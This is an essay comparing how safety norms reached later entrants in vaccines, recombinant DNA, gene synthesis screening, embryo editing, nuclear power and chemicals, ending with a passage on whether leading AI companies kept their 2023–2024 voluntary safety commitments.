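### The polio vaccine and Cutter Laboratories

Jonas Salk of the University of Pittsburgh made his polio vaccine by growing the virus and killing it with formaldehyde, so that it gave immunity without causing the disease. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, paid for the work and for a 1954 field trial in which about 440,000 children received the vaccine. The results came out on 12 April 1955, and the government licensed the vaccine that afternoon. One of the six firms under contract to the foundation began shipping less than four hours after getting its licence, according to *Who is responsible, and why, for the chaotic confusion*, a journalist's account from that August.

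On the night of 26 April, the US Public Health Service learned of six cases of paralytic polio in children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley, California. The Surgeon General banned Cutter's vaccine at once and halted the whole vaccination programme on 7 May. Some of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus. About 70,000 people developed mild polio, 200 were permanently paralysed and 10 died, according to the vaccine specialist Offit, in *Companies, Courts, and Cutter Case*. A University of Southern California page, *The Cutter Incident*, gives 40,000 cases but the same numbers of people paralysed and killed.

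Cutter doesn't seem to have been reckless. It followed its instructions exactly, according to City Journal's *Why New Vaccines Are Scarce*, and government inspectors had approved its plant, but the instructions were part of the problem.

Salk believed formaldehyde killed the virus at a steady rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, each dose starts with a million live virus particles and the treatment kills nine in ten every 12 hours. After three days, one particle remains per dose, and after six days, one remains per million doses. No practical test can find so few, so the manufacturer has to measure the decline over the first days and trust that it continues at the same rate.

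It did not continue at Cutter. Offit explains that poor filtration left cell debris in the fluid, which shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor's (2006) review of Offit's book, lists several other causes, including an extremely virulent strain and a killing process that the manufacturers did not fully understand. A switch to glass filters seemed trivial but had enormous consequences.

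Experts still disagreed about the process when the case reached court. According to Time's *Medicine*, Salk testified that he could make safe vaccine every time in his own laboratory, and that other manufacturers could have done so too. Time reported that Wendell Stanley, a Nobel prizewinner who studied viruses, replied that he had often seen the decline depart from Salk's straight line, including in big vaccine factories. Both could have been right if the line was straight only in well-filtered fluid. In that case, Salk's laboratory filtered its fluid well, but nobody had written down how much this mattered, so the manufacturers could not have learned it from the instructions.

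The safety tests should have caught the mistake, but Stanley called them "grossly inadequate" in the light of later knowledge. If one dose in a thousand contains live virus, a test of 60 doses will miss it 94 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for a test of 1,500 doses.

At least one stricter rule was also dropped before the vaccine reached the market. The foundation had told manufacturers to report any difficulty in killing the virus and to produce 11 lots in a row without live virus. According to City Journal, the Laboratory of Biologics Control, the government body that set the safety tests, had no such requirement. The vaccine had also gone through three sets of tests during the field trial, but that practice ended.

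Officials responded quickly with new standards on 27 May, which required larger samples, a longer killing process with two successive clean tests, and another test after bottling. The test after bottling addressed a separate suspicion that live virus had entered the vaccine during bottling. Cutter was the only manufacturer that bottled vaccine in a building where staff handled live virus, which the rules had allowed. Cutter may not have been the only firm with a problem. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes 37 cases connected with another manufacturer, Wyeth, that stayed confidential.

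The jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but held it liable anyway, because its vaccine had caused the disease it was supposed to prevent. After that, a manufacturer could no longer assume that obeying the rules would protect it, which gave it a reason to understand its own process. But Treanor reports Offit's argument that the precedent also nearly destroyed the American vaccine industry. A company that fears unlimited claims may stop making vaccines instead of learning to make them more safely.

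### Recombinant DNA and the companies outside the guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another. Nobody knew whether a harmless laboratory bacterium might become dangerous if given new genes. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause some of these experiments until an international meeting could discuss them.

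The meeting took place in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, participants agreed that researchers should consider containment when designing an experiment, and that the effectiveness of the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists of handling dangerous organisms, so they had to borrow some of their safety habits from microbiologists.

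The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in July 1976. The NIH could withdraw funding from a laboratory that broke the guidelines, but it had no such power over companies it didn't fund. People raised this gap before the guidelines came out, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, but most of the drug companies that soon adopted the technique had no such link to its pioneers.

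Companies seem to have broadly followed the guidelines. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* concludes that the guidelines influenced how the private sector thought and acted, which is a weaker claim than saying that firms obeyed them. From 1980 companies could voluntarily submit their plans to the NIH and keep their trade secrets confidential, and the drug company Eli Lilly did so before producing insulin on a large scale. But the NIH could not punish companies that didn't take part, and the voluntary submissions don't show what those companies were doing.

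Companies had several reasons to comply besides agreeing with the scientists, and one was local law. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone who did such work there, whoever paid for it. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules of this kind enabled the commercial industry around Boston. A company could show worried neighbours that it met a published standard, and it could plan a laboratory without fearing a sudden ban. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world, though it might have had one anyway because of its universities.

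Companies also had to think about Congress, which considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the guidelines to private work, though none passed. Firms that already complied could argue that no statute was necessary, and a public violation would have helped the bills' supporters. Liability was probably another reason to comply, since a company that had ignored the national guidelines would have had trouble defending itself in court if a modified organism had escaped and hurt someone.

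The NIH loosened its strict rules as early as December 1978, after coordinating with European scientists who also wanted fewer restrictions. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* notes that the new version suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. By the early 1980s the NIH had exempted some kinds of experiments and left more decisions to local committees.

Loosening the guidelines was consistent with Asilomar's principle that containment should match the estimated risk, because the estimate fell as researchers gained experience without any known disaster. The change could still look like a safety norm decaying under pressure, since the scientists who helped loosen the guidelines were also restricted by them. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss had warned before the guidelines appeared that the scientists helping to write them might seem to have a vested interest.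 But the NIH announced the changes openly, whereas at Millstone and in Microsoft's cloud business, managers still professed the old priority while staff learned to work around it.

The rules became less strict, so nobody knows whether companies would have followed the 1976 version for decades. The most expensive precautions lasted only a few years, and firms that complied early could reasonably expect the requirements to loosen.

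### Gene synthesis from voluntary screening to federal rules

By the 2000s, a laboratory could order a gene instead of extracting it from an organism. It sent the sequence to a company, which made the DNA chemically and mailed it back. This helps researchers develop vaccines and treatments, but a customer might also order part of a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The company compares the order with known dangerous sequences and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

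In 2009 several manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. That November the US Department of Health and Human Services published its first draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), which was also voluntary. Consortium members are usually said to account for about 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis, a high share for a voluntary body. However, screening has become relatively more expensive because orders have multiplied and an expert still has to review the doubtful ones.

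In October 2023 a team led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt tested the companies with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that the team had ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 firms. The buyer used a false name and had no connection with influenza research, but 36 of the firms shipped the DNA.

Membership of the consortium made little difference. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024), 12 of the 13 members in the test shipped, which leaves 24 that shipped among the 25 other firms. One firm in each group did not ship, so the rates are 92 and 96 per cent. Only one company recognised a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

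In the companies' defence, each could see only its own orders, not what the others were supplying. No law required them to screen, and Esvelt did not put all the blame on them. The test was deliberately hard, so it is a poor guide to how often members stop less careful buyers. It does show that a firm could belong to the consortium, run its screening software and still send a stranger something it should have questioned. The consortium's market share measured how much of the market had promised to screen, much as the auditor at La Porte had recorded that a gas detector existed.

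Later evidence is thinner but points the same way. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes a 2025 test in which its writers had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions. The test covered only one small order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), the biosecurity funders Monrad, Janika and Tessa say they want more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Their targets are based on the number of companies rather than market share, so a small supplier with lax habits counts as much as a large one.

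The US government first tried to influence firms through research funding. A 2024 framework was to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids from firms that complied with it, starting in April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. But firms mostly vouched for their own compliance. A presidential order then called for a replacement, which the White House published on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

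The new policy is much stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers to federally funded scientists must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening tools that a government institute has checked. The institute will also test the suppliers. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

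The policy has the same gap as the 1976 guidelines, because it binds laboratories that the federal government funds and leaves out private ones. A supplier that sells to both may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that many will. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to bear the cost. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards. Major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market, and bills were pending in both chambers of Congress in November 2026.

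Heads of leading AI companies have also asked for a law, in an open letter that HEAL Security reposted, because they worry that AI could help someone design a biological weapon. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that even without a treaty, foreign firms may screen so that they can sell to the large American market. That argument depends on how many of a firm's customers have federal grants.

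Part of the new policy covers benchtop synthesisers, which let companies and laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a supplier. New machines sold to federally funded researchers must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, except for limited offline use. Because the precaution is built into the machine, users don't have to agree with it or understand it. But machines already in use are exempt, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, China Science Daily). Gronvall also noted that people can alter a pathogen without synthesising its DNA from scratch.

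### Embryo editing after He Jiankui

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the child it becomes, and the child can pass the changes on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the risks were better understood and there was broad social agreement. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who had helped develop the editing tool CRISPR, had already held a meeting in California where Paul Berg and other scientists urged the same restraint.

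In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He must have known the norm against this and the reasons for it. He had trained in the United States and told several American scientists about his plans, and he had just published a list of ethical principles for this kind of work, which the journal later retracted.

A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. In 2019 Berg joined scientists and ethicists from seven countries in calling for "a global moratorium on all clinical uses of human germline editing", as quoted by the University of Barcelona. Since 2015 the US Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration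 (FDA) to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

As far as the public knows, nobody has followed He's example. *Build-A-Baby*, in the student magazine Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, still described his case as the only known one. His work was illegal, but several companies now want to do the same thing legally. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie became the first to announce such a plan publicly, for a company she called Manhattan Project and later Manhattan Genomics. She told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions".

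Two other start-ups had similar ambitions, according to Undark (2026). One, Bootstrap Bio, closed in late 2025, and Tie said her own company had closed the following March. The stated reasons were money problems and internal conflict, so the closures are weak evidence that the norm stopped anyone, although the controversy may have kept investors away. Within the same month, Tie was running a new company, Origin Genomics. By September it was testing its technology in cells and hoped to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks (Stein, 2026).

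The third company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million. Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive* reports that its early investors include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, studied under Doudna, so this later entrant does have a personal tie to a pioneer. He says the company is doing only preclinical research and plans to publish its results. He seems to have kept his teacher's concern for evidence, but his company, formed to develop embryo editing, has a reason to want the moratorium to end.

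Both surviving companies have considered ways around the American ban. Preventive has looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes such editing, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which let patients use some treatments the FDA hasn't approved. These plans imply that the founders don't accept the rule against edited pregnancies. But both companies accept one of the reasons for it, that the procedure must first be shown to be safe, and want to drop the rule once they have shown this.

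Safety is also the reason most likely to weaken. In earlier experiments at Columbia University, Dieter Egli's team used CRISPR to cut a faulty gene out of embryos, and the repair failed in about half of them. Some lost an entire chromosome, Zimmer (2026) reported. In June 2026 Egli's team described embryos edited with a gentler method. The chemist Alexis Komor, who was not involved, told Scientific American that "the cat's out of the bag". Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, still want to wait at least ten years, partly because safety is unproven. They also cite a lack of medical need and unresolved questions of ethics and governance, neither of which a laboratory result would settle.

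Scientists' support for the norm may already be weaker than it looks. In an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist in Boston reported hearing over the past year from scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so. Private belief in the norm may therefore be fading even though practice has so far held, at least in public. This differs from DuPont, which kept professing its norm after its practice had lapsed. A few conversations cannot show how common this private dissent is, but if it is common, the law is restraining scientists more than consensus is.

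### When the norms reached outsiders

Outsiders were most likely to adopt a norm when someone who controlled something they needed required it. A company in Cambridge could not legally do recombinant DNA work without following the guidelines. A DNA supplier that wants customers with federal grants will soon have to pass a government test. The voluntary consortium could promise its members a good reputation, but a firm could sell DNA without joining. Members that screened badly also kept their customers.

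He Jiankui's case showed that knowing the reason for a rule is not enough to make people follow it. Cutter followed its rule but lacked knowledge that might have told its staff when the rule was failing. Inspectors can deal with the first problem by checking whether people comply. The second is harder, as it was in 1955, when inspectors relied on the same flawed tests as the manufacturer. Publishing a safety procedure therefore helps later entrants only as far as the people who wrote it understand why it works, and they may not know which of their own habits matter.

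A norm that later entrants accept when compliance is cheap may not last if compliance becomes more expensive. Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging case, but its rules became less strict within three years, and companies could expect this. For gene synthesis firms, the burden has grown since 2009, as they have more orders to check and face cheaper competitors.

Famous cases like these are a biased sample, and the new American policy may provide a better test. After October 2027, suppliers that sell only to private customers will know exactly what good screening involves but, unless Congress acts, will still be free to ignore it. If testers place the same orders with these suppliers and with certified firms, comparing how often each group refuses should show how much of the norm spreads without being required.

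## Industry bodies: pledges without penalties and inspection with them

Members of the gene synthesis consortium could screen orders badly and still keep their customers. An industry body with inspectors and penalties might do better. American nuclear operators founded one, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. American chemical companies started a safety program called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. For more than a decade, the program did not require outside checks of its members' work.

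In both industries, one company's accident had hurt all the others. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40 to 58 per cent during the 1980s. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish between chemical companies. A careful company therefore had reason to worry about careless ones, but also to leave the effort to others, because it would benefit from the industry's better reputation either way.

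### How INPO inspects a reactor

A team of 15 to 20 people visits each American nuclear plant about every two years, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team includes INPO staff and employees of other utilities. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance, engineering and training, and assess the plant's safety culture. Their standards, which INPO and the utilities write together, often go beyond what the law requires.

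In 2006 the utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on inspection teams. Team members see how another company works and bring ideas back to their own, so the inspections also spread habits between firms that share no founders.

At the end of a visit, the team rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced) and tells the utility's chief executive the rating. INPO does not publish the ratings. But *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes a closed annual meeting at which its president showed the chief executives one another's results. Those with the worst ratings had to face colleagues whose own reactors might have to close if a poorly rated plant had an accident.

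If a plant doesn't improve, INPO's head can take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend the utility's INPO membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. Suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance, and the utilities' joint insurer can read INPO's inspection reports.

The price of insurance seems to have been a weaker incentive than the threat of losing it. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the average reactor's premium for damage to the public at about $800,000 a year. The insurer could lower this by up to 20 per cent for a good safety record or raise it by up to 30 per cent for a bad one, a difference of about $400,000 a year between the best and worst records. By comparison, they assumed that the first utilities to install the emergency systems required after Three Mile Island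 would each spend $17 million.

### Peach Bottom, Davis-Besse and INPO's record

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how long a company could resist this pressure. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, bypassed the chief executive with a scathing assessment of the company's management. It reached the board, and the two most senior executives soon left. The company did not respond properly until it had lost the use of its reactors.

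INPO normally shares its findings about a plant only with the owner, although it encourages plants to let the NRC read the reports on site. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to give the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC did its own inspection and then ordered a shutdown.

INPO had also been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before March 2002, when workers found a large hole in the lid of its reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. Managers had repeatedly put off cleaning and inspecting the lid properly. As at Millstone, regular inspections had not stopped managers from putting output ahead of safety.

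INPO described Davis-Besse as a defining moment for the industry and blamed it partly on the plant's safety culture. It told every American plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors. In 2003 it began special visits to look for this kind of corrosion. It published principles for a strong safety culture in November 2004 and added them to its inspection standards the following May. INPO says its inspectors had paid attention to the habits these principles describe since 1979, but it wrote them down as a standard only 25 years later, after the near-disaster at Davis-Besse.

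The industry's overall record is much better than these cases suggest. In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had none of these shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

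These figures come from INPO and do not show how much of the improvement it caused. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, companies with many reactors bought plants from smaller owners, and reactors became more reliable in other countries too. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. Rees still thought INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but INPO's own Jeff Place gave the utilities' staff most of the credit in an American Nuclear Society interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

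The NRC also grades plants favourably, but its grades are too generous to distinguish much between them. It put 90 of the 95 US reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

### Responsible Care's early years

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, required its members to join Responsible Care and adopt more than 100 management practices in areas such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. But it did not specify what results they had to achieve. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

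Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association said it would expel members that persistently broke the rules, but it never expelled any.

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how the association gradually added some peer pressure. From 1996 it gave a committee of its board the names of companies that were falling behind, and some firms reportedly resigned when pressed to do more. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of their performance and send them the results. This resembled the meetings at which INPO showed executives one another's ratings, but the association still had no compulsory inspections. About half its members had chosen to have an outside review, and they could keep the findings private.

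### What membership did to pollution and accidents

To find out whether the pledge changed what companies did, King and Lenox used emissions reports that American plants had to file with the government. They covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and measured emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity. They compared each plant's reported emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and line of business, then tested whether members improved on this measure faster than other firms.

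Members improved more slowly than non-members. They had been dirtier than comparable firms to begin with, so some may have joined to protect their image. But the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms, partly because this test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

They also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. They estimated that non-members cut emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster from 1990 than before, while members sped up their cuts by less than two points. One explanation they suggest is that campaigners and regulators turned their attention to companies that had not signed, in which case the pledge reduced pollution mainly among non-members.

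A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted more carefully for companies choosing whether to join. It followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it should not by itself make Dow's Louisiana plant cleaner. If the Louisiana plant improved after Dow joined under such pressure, membership would be a more plausible cause.

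On average, they found no improvement from membership. The 95 per cent range for its effect on toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In several versions of the analysis, members polluted 7 to 9 per cent more than equivalent non-members, which would cancel out more than a year of the industry's usual progress. But those increases were statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard when researchers have tried many versions. The evidence that the pledge failed to cut pollution is much stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

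Pollution may also be the wrong test for a programme that companies started because of Bhopal. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted that plant managers might have put more effort into preventing accidents than into cutting pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership reduced accidents by roughly 70 per cent. That is surprisingly large for a programme with so little enforcement, and the estimate depends on a similar method of allowing for who joined. But if it is even partly right, companies followed the pledge when breaking it could lose them a plant and neglected it when the harm fell mostly on their neighbours.

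### Certification, customers and inspectors

The association began to require outside certification in 2002, after the period that both pollution studies cover, so the studies cannot show whether certification helped. The type of check matters too. Nash explains that reviewers under the earlier optional scheme confirmed that a company had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan would work. The auditor at DuPont's La Porte plant later made a similar mistake.

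Chemical distributors, which store and deliver the manufacturers' products, set up a stricter programme. In 1995 their association expelled three companies for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. After it voted in 1998 to require on-site inspections, it expelled nine more that refused. By April 2000 outside inspectors had visited more than 120 companies and told three to fix problems and pay for another inspection.

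These distributors competed with one another, but they had a commercial reason to accept inspection. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the firms that handled their chemicals, and distributors were tired of separate audits by each supplier. A distributor that failed inspection could lose the right to sell a manufacturer's products. Nash describes a study of 16 mid-sized chemical companies, all of which had begun auditing the firms that carried their goods. Manufacturers seem to have been more willing to enforce their standards on business partners than on one another. But Nash noted that nobody had tested whether the distributors' programme made them safer.

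Government inspectors can also make a voluntary promise more likely to last. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied industrial sites covered by the US Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to look for and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

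The last result is discouraging because sites with poor records have the most to gain from policing themselves. It also means a regulator cannot frighten these sites into making promises and then stop inspecting them.

### Nuclear operators that came later

After the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators founded an international counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Nearly every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it, including many in countries that adopted nuclear power decades after the United States. Its teams inspect plants much as INPO's do but include people from several countries. At American plants, a WANO inspection replaces an INPO one about once every six years.

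WANO has less power to get its members to follow its advice. They answer to many national regulators, some much weaker than the NRC, and don't share a single insurance system that could make ignoring the advice costly.

South Korea learned to build reactors from American and other foreign companies and later exported its own. Its state-owned operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, belonged to WANO. In February 2012 the country's oldest reactor lost all electrical power for 12 minutes during maintenance, and managers hid this from the regulator for about a month. That November the company admitted that suppliers had used forged quality certificates for thousands of parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the regulator found that test results for safety-related control cables were also forged. It ordered two reactors to shut down and kept two others from starting.

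The forgeries are weak evidence about WANO, because its inspectors study how a plant operates and would not normally check a testing laboratory's paperwork. The hidden power failure is stronger evidence, because the company had belonged to WANO for years and its staff still concealed a serious event, as they might have done if it had never joined.

Some new American reactor companies may have even less contact with such bodies. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to set up a programme that would let companies test new reactor designs with the department's approval instead of an NRC licence. He set 4 July 2026 as the target for at least three reactors to start a chain reaction. Several of the companies the department chose were only a few years old and had never operated a reactor.

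Such a company can hire experienced nuclear engineers, who may bring the industry's habits with them. But an NRC-licensed utility has the regulator and its insurer pushing it to take INPO seriously, while a start-up testing a reactor under the Energy Department's rules may have neither, and it has a deadline to meet. By contrast, TerraPower, which applied to the NRC for permission to build its plant in Wyoming, is an INPO member, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. TerraPower's case shows that a newcomer can choose to join, but a company that has already accepted the NRC's oversight has more reason to.

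### The conditions behind INPO's influence

INPO started with several advantages that Responsible Care lacked, which matters to anyone who wants a similar body for AI developers.

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care before 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Fewer than 30 members in 2007 | Up to about 190 members, in an industry with roughly 1,500 firms |
| Losses from another firm's accident | A shared bill, damaged reputation and possible shutdowns | Mainly damaged reputation |
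| Competition for customers | Little until the late 1990s | Strong |
| Inspection reports | Confidential, but open to the insurer | Optional, and private to each company |
| Regulator | Inspectors at every plant and the power to close it | Many more plants to watch |
| Lobbying | None to promote nuclear power | One of the association's main jobs |

Inspection was practical because there were few firms. An organisation with about 360 staff could visit every plant regularly. The chief executives also knew one another, which made it easier to embarrass one in front of the others than it would be in a group of 190 companies, where many executives are strangers.

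American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident. When Dubin and Rothwell wrote, every owner had to pay up to $5 million per reactor if damage to the public from an accident anywhere in the country exceeded the private insurance. The maximum has since risen to more than $150 million. Chemical companies had no such arrangement. They shared mainly a reputation, and King and Lenox argue that a trade association can protect it by changing public opinion without fixing the underlying problem.

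But equal shares give a company more reason to monitor other companies than to improve its own plant. In a model by Dubin and Rothwell, the maximum payment is $65 million and a utility can reduce its share by 30 per cent by installing a new safety system. The typical utility would then install the system after 1.65 years instead of 3.58.

Weak competition helped at first, because a utility with a local monopoly lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor, but it may not be essential. INPO reported in 2007 that its members still shared safety information after many states had opened their electricity markets to competition. Members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage or in lawsuits. The chemical distributors also accepted inspections and expulsions while competing for customers.

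Secrecy can help managers speak more openly, since a frank report will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But it also prevents customers and neighbours from learning which plants did badly, and outside researchers from testing whether the ratings predict accidents. King and Lenox saw a similar danger in Responsible Care, where poor performers could use their membership to look as good as other members. They concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can discover poor performance and punish it.

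The main outsider for INPO was the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom supports his view that INPO needed the NRC. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill reached a similar conclusion when it considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chair, Bill Reilly, wanted one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). The commission saw that drillers, like nuclear operators, depended on government permission and on one another's reputations, but it warned that differences between the industries would make the model hard to copy, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reported. In 2011 the oil industry set up its own safety centre, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association that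 lobbies for the industry.

Two bodies are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most, since INPO had nearly all of them and Responsible Care had few. A change at the NRC may provide better evidence. NRC staff have proposed changes to reactor inspections that they say would focus on the most important safety issues. The proposals partly respond to a presidential order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". If the NRC inspects less and plants still act on INPO's criticism, the utilities' own habits and shared losses may matter more than Rees thought.

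## What the leading AI companies did with their own commitments

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO. Their safety promises are voluntary, and each company mostly decides for itself whether it has kept them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI and considered these promises the weakest in design, although they cover the most capable systems.

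The founders of the leading companies are mostly still in charge. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, however, and Google's own founders gave up their executive posts in 2019. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within a week. These companies have lost many safety staff but have hardly been tested by the loss of a founder, so if their norms have weakened, that happened while the people who set them were still in charge.

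### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make new models misbehave, to protect unreleased weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

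The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company behind the frontier could sign it and take on few obligations. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024.

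The 16 companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit later that month also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the companies' promises to the White House in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text, and looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

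The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The companies that wrote the first safety frameworks could therefore document more of what they had promised than most other signatories could, but not all of it.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but it cannot exceed 21 if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above two-thirds.)

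Companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Some later signatories hardly develop models of their own and had little reason to describe how they protect model weights.

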